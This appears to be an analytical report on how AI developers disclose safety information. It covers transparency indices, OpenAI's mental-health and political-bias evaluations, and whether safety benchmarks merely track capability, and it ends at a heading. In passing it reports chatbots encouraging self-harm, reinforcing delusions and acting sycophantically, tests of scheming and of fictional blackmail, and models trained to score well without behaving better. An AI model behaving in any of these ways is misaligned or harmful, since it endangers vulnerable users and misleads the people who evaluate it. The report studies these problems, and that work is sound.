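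The new information varied in value. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card for Jurassic-2 and disclosed the carbon emissions from training it. But scores for information on the workers who prepare training data rose from 17% to 50% largely because several companies said that they hired no such workers from outside. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about a tool for detecting AI-written text, which the company had withdrawn because it was inaccurate. The raters were also generous, giving a company a point if it explicitly said that it did not share the information in question.

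Some companies told the index's raters that they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent the companies were, so the index encouraged participation partly by giving customers something to ask about.

In 2025 the average fell by 17 points, but the two editions are not directly comparable. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the raters made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 6 points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72, but the other seven all fell, by an average of about 15 points.

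The share of companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined told the raters that it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the rest averaged 25. Part of that gap arises because companies can reveal things in their reports that the raters could not find by searching, but companies that decline may also be more secretive in general.

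Some of the decline was real. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name its provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2 but published no such list for Llama 4. A public rating therefore does not guarantee that companies will keep disclosing the same information.

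The 2025 edition did bring out new information on one safety question, how companies protect their models from theft. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the White House such protection found that 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, and the raters attribute the better result to disclosures that companies made for the index.

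### Why the largest developers score alike

Five companies in the 2025 index belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. All five scored near the middle, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31.

The earlier editions support the raters' view that large companies mainly try to avoid a low score. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five companies shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Over the same period, Amazon rose from 12 to 39 and Meta fell from 54 to 31. This is roughly what we would expect if companies cared only about avoiding the bottom, since low scorers would improve while high scorers lost interest. However, the raters changed their method twice during those years, which may explain some of the convergence.

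The five companies also differ in what they disclose, and they can reach similar totals for different reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70. xAI, which also develops frontier models, tied for last place, so not every large developer tries to avoid a low score.

The raters' other explanation is that each company's own priorities matter more than the pressures they all face. They point to the 34 indicators on data, computing power and other resources. Developers have strong reasons to keep this information secret, including copyright lawsuits and competition, yet IBM disclosed all of it, while Midjourney and Mistral disclosed none. Scores ranging from zero to 34 show that the shared pressures made disclosure neither impossible nor compulsory.

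Common pressure therefore does not settle what a company publishes, but pressure could still have a large effect, because companies face different amounts of it. IBM's business customers expect more documentation than consumers do, and its disclosures probably also help competitors less. The raters scored IBM on a family of small models, one of which the company said cost $10 million to build. Competitors would learn more from similar details about a frontier model. But selling to businesses is not enough to make a company open, since Amazon does so too and scored only 39.

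The total score is also a poor measure of safety reporting. OpenAI's total of 35 was below average, but the company earned three of the five points on risks and four of the five on safeguards, the same as Anthropic. Google earned one point on risks and two on safeguards, Meta earned one on risks and none on safeguards, and xAI earned none on either. When they released their models, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what the models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of their risks.

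### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety as a whole, although most of its evidence comes from documents they publish. Its staff collect the evidence and send companies a survey about matters they rarely disclose, such as protection for whistleblowers and the internal use of new models. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from A+ to F in six areas:

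- **Risk assessment:** tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders
- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, privacy and, since 2026, serious incidents and military use
- **Safety frameworks:** how the company identifies, measures and controls risks
- **Existential safety:** plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- **Governance and accountability:** company structure and whistleblowing
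- **Information sharing:** openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation

The experts decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence should count. The institute averages their grades in each area, then averages the six areas. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covered evidence up to 8 November. The next edition (2026) came out in July and covered evidence up to 3 June.

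| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Both times |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Both times |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | 2026 only |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | Neither time |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | 2025 only |
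| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI went from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points. Between the editions, two experts left the panel, one joined, and the institute added the two indicators on incidents and military use.

The larger changes at Meta and xAI are more informative because both companies started with almost the same poor grade. Meta then disclosed more, while xAI disclosed less. In December 2025, the institute urged Meta to answer its survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. Meta also published more detail on how it identifies risks and ran more evaluations, and its grade rose. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the survey, and its grade fell by almost half.

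Even Meta's improvement may have had causes other than public criticism. The experts noticed that the company took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a leadership change. The Future of Life Institute reports that five developers, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

Companies have mostly fixed what was easy to fix. In the December edition, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with completing the survey and sharing details of their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic promised to publish its policy soon and had done so by June 2026.

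The companies did not meet more demanding requests. In December the institute criticised Anthropic for leaving a human uplift trial out of its latest risk assessment. Such a trial compares people who use an AI model with people who don't, to measure how much the model helps people do something harmful. Six months later, the experts found that no company had run one on the main model under review. Both editions also asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for measurable risk thresholds and found that outside reviews were not truly independent.

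### The objection that ratings reward paperwork

A rating based on public documents can reward a company for good writing, so a developer with weak tests and a long report may score higher than one with careful tests and a short report.

Some features of the AI Safety Index invite this objection. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore earn credit for cooperating with the institute or agreeing with it. Companies with no safety framework also got some credit in that area for signing safety commitments that one expert dismissed as "generic".

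Bommasani and colleagues raise the same objection to their own index, warning that companies can treat transparency as a game or use it to distract from more serious questions. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working once people aim for it. Companies' entries in the index became longer in 2025, partly because they began to explain why they were withholding information, so a longer entry may simply contain more refusals. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic repeated the same statement that the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged for 33 indicators that it did not disclose the information.

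Both groups of raters accept much of this criticism. Bommasani and colleagues reply that publishing information is not enough by itself but can help if independent auditors, experts and affected communities use it. The 2025 edition also made it harder to earn points with empty answers. The raters had previously given a point for any clear description of several things a model could do, however broad. They now require a list of the abilities the company specifically trained it to have. To get credit for a reproducible test, a company must publish the code and prompts, and only IBM did this for its risk tests.

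The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, and that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or merely says little about them. It tries to compensate with outside benchmark results, news reports and information about lawsuits, which have made a difference in some cases. For example, the experts grading Meta considered its whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but lowered its governance grade because the company had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising it.

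That method detects bad conduct only after it becomes public. For example, companies rarely disclose how much they spend protecting their models from theft, so the institute does not grade it. Critics who rely on published information will find it easier to demand another document than to check whether a company follows the ones it has.

### How system cards differ in 2026

System cards range from six pages, for Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, to more than 200, for Anthropic's September 2026 card. Page counts are an imperfect measure of how much a developer reports about safety, because about 67 pages of Anthropic's card cover the model's general capabilities and welfare, and the company's overall judgement of risk is in a separate report.

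The content also differs. For the July 2026 index, experts graded what each company had disclosed about assessing the risks of its main model.

| Company | Grade for risk assessment | What the experts found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | The widest range of risks and a variety of outside testers |
| Anthropic | C+ | Strong tests of autonomous research and of scheming (covertly pursuing other goals), but little outside involvement |
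| Google DeepMind | C+ | Model cards slightly less detailed than those of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Meta | D+ | More tests than before, but none for manipulation |
| xAI | D- | No results on whether the model can do AI research, and weak efforts to bring out its full abilities |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | F | Little or nothing to assess |

A year after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's safety reporting had moved close to that of the other two leading developers. Press criticism may have contributed, but so may new laws and the example of its competitors.

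The lowest-ranked companies have not caught up, though some respond to outsiders in other ways. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, answered the institute's survey both times, but by June 2026 it still had not published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit.

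## Do developers measure what they are criticised for?

Developers build tests for faults that critics complain about, sometimes within weeks. In October 2025, two months after the family of a teenager who killed himself sued OpenAI, the company published its first scores for conversations about psychosis and emotional dependence. That autumn OpenAI and Anthropic also published tests of political bias, after the US government told its agencies not to buy "woke" AI. Each company designed its own test and chose which result to announce, and those choices greatly affected the published figures.

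### OpenAI's tests of conversations about mental health

Adam Raine died in April 2025, aged 16. His family sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life, according to the Media Diversity Institute's *Growing Concerns of Link Between AI and Mental Health*. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The chatbot might suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

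The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the tests that followed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, it had already said it was working on better tests for emotional distress. Outside events seem to have affected the timing. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but was speaking sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases".

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. On 27 October it published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and a technical companion, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It announced that, because of the update, 65% to 80% fewer answers fell short of its standards.

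To get that figure, OpenAI first wrote guides to three kinds of conversation: ones with signs of psychosis or mania, ones about self-harm and suicide, and ones in which a user depends emotionally on the chatbot. The guides describe good and bad answers, and OpenAI used them to train and judge the model. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal answers.

OpenAI then measured the model in three ways. Another AI model graded its answers in more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area. OpenAI also estimated how often ChatGPT's answers to real users fell short before and after the update. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations as desirable or undesirable.

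| Area | Compliant answers on the automated test, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Fall in failures on that test | Fall in failures in live traffic since August GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |

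The headline figure comes from the live-traffic column, which is defensible because live traffic is what users experience. But OpenAI gave only the relative fall, so readers can't tell whether bad answers fell from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, both of which are 65% reductions. For self-harm, the figure also includes the effect of other safeguards introduced alongside the new model. If OpenAI had led with the clinicians' assessment, the headline would have been a reduction of 39% to 52%.

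The clinicians also used an older model, GPT-4o, as the baseline for the update, while all the other figures in the table start from the GPT-5 version of 15 August. An older baseline should normally make progress look bigger. In its August post, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor answers in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o.

If GPT-4o gives 100 poor answers to people with signs of psychosis or mania, the August GPT-5 gives about 75. The update cuts those by 65%, to 26, which is 74% fewer than GPT-4o gave. The clinicians found a reduction of only 39% from GPT-4o, which would leave 61 poor answers, or 19% fewer than the August model gave. The same update can therefore look like an improvement of anywhere from 19% to 89%, depending on the judge and the comparison model. The 19% and 74% figures are rough because they combine results from different sets of conversations.

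Two features of the automated test help explain why it gave the highest figure for psychosis and mania. The grader applied the same standards that OpenAI had used in training, whereas clinicians could apply their own. OpenAI also chose conversations that its existing models had handled badly. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes these as typically very long and containing bad answers from past models. Choosing them makes the test hard, as OpenAI intended, but it also gives the old models a low starting score, so a new model would probably score better even if it had improved little.

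OpenAI measured smaller improvements on its older self-harm tests. In the addendum of 27 October, failures fell by 47% on conversations that revealed an intention to self-harm and by 44% on requests for instructions, compared with 61% on the newer test. When OpenAI reran the tests for the GPT-5.1 card two weeks later, the August and October models both scored 89.3% on intention, but the improvement on instructions had grown.

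### The caveats OpenAI printed

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It warned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can greatly affect the results, and it expected its estimates to change, perhaps materially.

It also explained that a detector for rare events produces many false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a real emergency, and the detector catches it but also flags one in every 1,000 of the others. Out of 10,000 conversations, it will flag about eleven, ten of them by mistake. A reported fall in bad answers could then depend partly on how the model treats people who are not in crisis.

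The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. OpenAI called this reliability "fair" and said that the automated tests' error rates do not represent ordinary use. The announcement gives the 65% to 80% figure in its subtitle and identifies the comparison model in a footnote.

It is difficult for outsiders to check how common such crises are. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* found records of chatbot interactions worsening psychosis for 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. The researchers considered this consistent with OpenAI's figures, but a share of diagnosed patients measures something different from a share of users or messages, so the similarity means little.

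### What outside tests of ChatGPT found

Outsiders also found that GPT-5 handled delusions better than GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two in long simulated conversations through the ChatGPT interface. GPT-5 reinforced delusions about a third as strongly as GPT-4o and escalated them about a sixth as strongly. The two behaved alike for the first few turns but diverged sharply in the second half, where OpenAI had admitted a weakness. When the conversation began as open-ended intellectual exploration, however, GPT-5 behaved much more like GPT-4o. The researchers warned that the large differences might not generalise, and they had only five conversations each for conspiracies and for mania or psychosis.

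Later models did better still. In *DelusionEval* (2026), GPT-4o endorsed delusions at a rate of 36.7%, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o was also worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 18.5%, so part of the later improvement reversed that decline.

Other results were less favourable. eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) reports that psychologists from King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK tested the free version and found some of its advice dangerous. *Beyond Simulations* put 30 questions about suicide to several models and counted how often the models answered directly. On questions that clinicians considered high-risk, GPT-5 did so 34% of the time and its successor GPT-5.1 79% of the time. In the highest-risk category, both almost never answered directly, except for one question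 that GPT-5.1 usually answered. A direct answer is not always harmful. The study also centres on Ash, a competing mental-health app that seldom answered any of the questions directly.

These studies compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, with its successors or with a rival product. To check the headline figure of 65% to 80%, someone would have to compare the August and October versions on real conversations, which OpenAI holds. Outsiders' tests have since become more realistic. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike.

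### Whether OpenAI kept the tests

In October OpenAI promised to add the two new topics, emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard testing. It included both in its November card for GPT-5.1 and in the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update.

| Model and date | Kind of test | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
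|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, October 2025 | Fixed conversations | 92.6% | 97.6% | 93.3% (intent), 89.0% (instructions) |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Fixed conversations | 88.3% | 94.5% | 90.9% (intent), 95.0% (instructions) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Simulated users | 98.5% | 99.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Simulated users | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Simulated users | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

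GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October model on both new tests. On the mental-health test, it scored 88.3%, compared with 94.4% for the October model in the same round of testing. OpenAI called this a "slight regression". In October, it had described progress as a fall in failures, and by that measure failures more than doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. OpenAI published the scores and said, with low confidence, that early data from live use pointed to a slight improvement.

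The November card also reported that GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, complied in only 46.6% of the difficult mental-health conversations. OpenAI had left this score out of its October announcement, which covered only the default model. In his blog post *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, Simon Willison complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contained.

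In March 2026 OpenAI replaced the fixed conversations with simulated users who react to the model's answers, explaining that models had come close to the maximum score on some of its earlier tests. It soon extended the new method to a reasoning model in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*. Simulated users can expose problems that develop gradually, but OpenAI also changed the scoring. The old test judged only the final answer, while the new score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy. A model that gave one dangerous answer in every twenty-reply conversation would still score 95%.

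These changes make progress hard to track from one card to the next. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on simulated self-harm conversations in March, 92.4% in May and 81.6% in August. OpenAI reports new scores for older models alongside those for each new model, so readers can still compare models within a card.

In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on self-harm, down from 96.7% for the previous default model, so the failure rate tripled. OpenAI said the decline was statistically significant but that it had not seen more bad answers in live experiments. It also introduced separate tests for users under 18, including one on eating disorders. In September OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which no single message reveals that the user may intend self-harm or violence.

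OpenAI's publicity has been less informative than its system cards. In May 2026, it reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that safe responses had "improved by 50%" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave no starting level, so the increase could have been, for example, from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI kept the tests and reported the declines when its scores started to fall, though it could have dropped the tests if it had wanted only good headlines. But it was still under pressure. According to the Media Diversity Institute, seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them for wrongful death. OpenAI's record therefore isn't evidence of what happens to a test after the pressure ends.

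### Political bias after the order against "woke" AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". Roytburg (2025) reports in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* that the order named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. Axios noted in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* that companies did not know how to show they complied.

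OpenAI published its test on 9 October, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings of each, from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
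- covering only one side of a question
- refusing to answer without a good reason

A grader scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The older models' worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, so a 30% reduction is a drop of about 0.03 to 0.04. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so part of each score may reflect the grader's strictness. If so, avoidable bias fell by more than 30%.

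OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The estimate covers responses on every subject, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the rarity of political questions partly explains the low figure.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) followed on 13 November. Anthropic sent each model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the requests in each pair coming from opposite political sides. One might ask for an argument in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and the other for one in favour of Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, counting a pair as even-handed if both were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.

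| Model | Developer | Even-handedness | Tested with the developer's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic had just added instructions on political balance to Claude's system prompt, and it acknowledged that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores. GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect its lack of a system prompt in the test, although Gemini had none either and came first.

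Anthropic made even-handedness its main measure, although two competitors scored slightly higher on it. Anthropic did better on another measure, how often a model acknowledged opposing views, where Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 46%. It published the test's code and data so that others could repeat the test, and later corrected Sonnet 4.5's score for acknowledging opposing views from 28% to 35%.

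A developer has a conflict of interest when its own model does the grading. Anthropic checked for this by having other models grade some of the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades for even-handedness agreed with Claude Opus 4.1's on 94% of pairs and with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on only 85%. But models trained on much the same text may share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that the grades are accurate.

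The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. In the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers GPT-5's grading of 250 prompts, Anthropic explained that GPT-5 sometimes accepted neutral replies that avoided the request, while Claude marked them down. Llama's 66% therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts such replies as even-handed. OpenAI had compared its grader's scores with its example answers but published no agreement rate.

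The two tests also measure different things. A model that wrote equally one-sided essays for both parties could score well on Anthropic's test, while OpenAI's grader might mark down both essays if the user had not asked for a one-sided answer. So OpenAI's 30% and Anthropic's 89% for GPT-5 are not directly comparable.

### Did the order cause the tests?

The July order cannot explain why Anthropic began to measure political bias. Anthropic says it has reported political bias assessments for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, five months before the order, and has trained Claude to be politically balanced since early 2024. Fortune corrected Roytburg's article the day it appeared because an earlier version had misstated when and why the training began.

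Pressure may still have changed how much Anthropic published. The earlier test required manual work, while the November version was automated and far larger, and it included competitors. By then David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had publicly accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. The February date also rules out only the order as the original cause, not earlier complaints by politicians and commentators about liberal chatbots.

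OpenAI's timing is harder to interpret. OpenAI said its test came from a "months-long effort" and mentioned an earlier update in July, the month of the order. It reported that angry liberal questions made its models less objective than angry conservative ones did, an awkward finding under a Republican administration looking for liberal bias. OpenAI planned to share further results, but in the bias section of its May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant, it tested whether the model stereotypes users by the gender their names suggest and did not report on political slant.

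Chatbots' political leanings may have changed less than what developers report about them. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had shifted much as politics in Washington changed. OpenAI considers such quizzes too narrow to show how bias appears in ordinary use, so GPT-5 could have improved on OpenAI's own test without its quiz results changing.

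### Why a responsive company would do the same

A company that cared only about its users would also test for what the public complains about. A lawsuit over a death can reveal a failure that the developer's own tests missed, and OpenAI's staff would have been negligent to ignore such a failure. OpenAI's October tests directly addressed the weakness it had admitted in August by including new long conversations chosen because the model was likely to fail in them. OpenAI also published the clinicians' less favourable results.

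The timing is less favourable to OpenAI, which ran the new mental-health tests on the August model only in retrospect. The public did not learn that this model had failed 73% of the difficult conversations about psychosis and mania until more than three weeks after OpenAI had replaced it. The dates are consistent with OpenAI having finished the test late or having waited until it had good news to report.

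Even a sincere company will miss some harms if it relies on complaints to find them. People complain when they can see an injury and trace it to a product, and they are more easily heard when a lawyer or politician supports them. Two studies from 2025 examine what AI companies research and report when fewer people complain.

### What developers measure less

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. An AI model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words about the risks of AI in everyday use, such as medical and financial settings, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors.

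After adjusting for shared authorship, they found such words in 4% of the companies' papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the universities'. Only six company papers dealt with sycophancy, persuasion and similar effects on users, and none from either group covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. OpenAI had a standard test for emotional reliance within seven months of the end of that period, and after one lawsuit.

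That contrast exaggerates how little the companies knew. The study's keywords for effects on users included "addictive" and "sycophancy" but not "emotional" or "suicide". The study also left out system cards. OpenAI says its test built on its own earlier work.

Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation either, since universities don't sell chatbots and studied these areas only slightly more. Strauss and colleagues argue that academics lack data on real use because companies keep it private. Customers do seem to influence which topics companies study. The share of papers covering factual and coding errors, which annoy paying users, is twice as high among company papers as among academic ones. For medical uses and misinformation, the share is less than half as high.

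In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias against social groups, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

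Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations 2.62. The method accounts for some of this gap. The researchers searched for outside evaluations of these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed papers, while they scored a developer's report 0 on every subject it left out. Changes over time in developers' own reports are more informative. On environmental costs, the average fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. Meta was an exception and still scored 3 for Llama 4.

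Interviews with developers' staff suggest that outside pressure affects these choices. One interviewee said companies run such evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Sexual, violent and other sensitive content got the most attention, partly because companies understand the risk to their reputation. Another interviewee said the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies "just don't report anything". In that case criticism seems to have reduced disclosure, which is consistent with the view that companies are punished for candour.

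Political pressure may have had opposite effects on how companies report two kinds of bias. Companies were publishing tests of bias against conservatives and liberals, but Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias against social groups had declined. Meta's score for this reporting fell from 3 for Llama 2 to 1 for Llama 4. An employee of a for-profit developer, interviewed in September 2025, said bias was "something we downplay" because of the political climate. This is one anonymous person's account, and the decline had begun well before the July order.

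## Do the published results show that models are safer?

A better score on a safety test does not always mean a safer model, even when every published number is true. The model may have become more capable, or its developer may have tested it only with safeguards or only without them. Some reports give scores without explaining why they imply safety, and training may have taught a model to do well on the tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

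Outsiders often can't repeat a developer's tests to find out whether its models are safer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies often reveal too little about their methods for others to reproduce the results.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks, the standard public tests for comparing models, measure anything besides general ability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They put the benchmarks on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a capability score. Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.58, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a tiny one from Alibaba,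 scored −7.56.

They then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
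|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday right and wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts that try to get past its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
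| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The 81.2% correlation between models' TruthfulQA scores and their general capabilities is about as high as the correlation between students' math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two competing American college admission tests. A developer could therefore announce progress on truthfulness after only training a bigger model. More capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, so a developer whose new model resists them better has probably worked on the problem.

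The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time and always claims 99%. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to accuracy × (1 − accuracy):

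- **Model A:** 0² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- **Model B:** 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.098

B gets the better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. A does better on RMS calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for RMS calibration error.

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. A higher score on one of these can still reflect a real improvement, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect. But the improvement would probably have come with greater capability anyway, and the same growth in capability gives the model more knowledge of weapons.

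Later work found the problem in BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may hold a stereotype or may just reason badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for treating part of BBQ as a safety measure.

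Scores on tests of how models act seem to depend less on capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to do dangerous things when they act as agents. Its safety scores had a correlation of only about 10% with models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues had counted those ratings as a test of alignment, so researchers don't fully agree on which tests measure safety.

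*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for up to 22 models. Scores on knowledge tests correlated 60% with completing customer-service tasks, but −44% with refraining from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When Wang and colleagues added more models, the second correlation weakened to −16%. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks among seven models also disappeared among 18. Correlations across a few dozen models are therefore rough, including those across the 26 models in the original study.

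Wang and colleagues also found that a useless model can outscore real ones on a benchmark called R-Judge. Models read records of what agents did and label each one safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time. The headline score combines these two rates as 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527), which comes to 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

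### Results from one side of the safeguards

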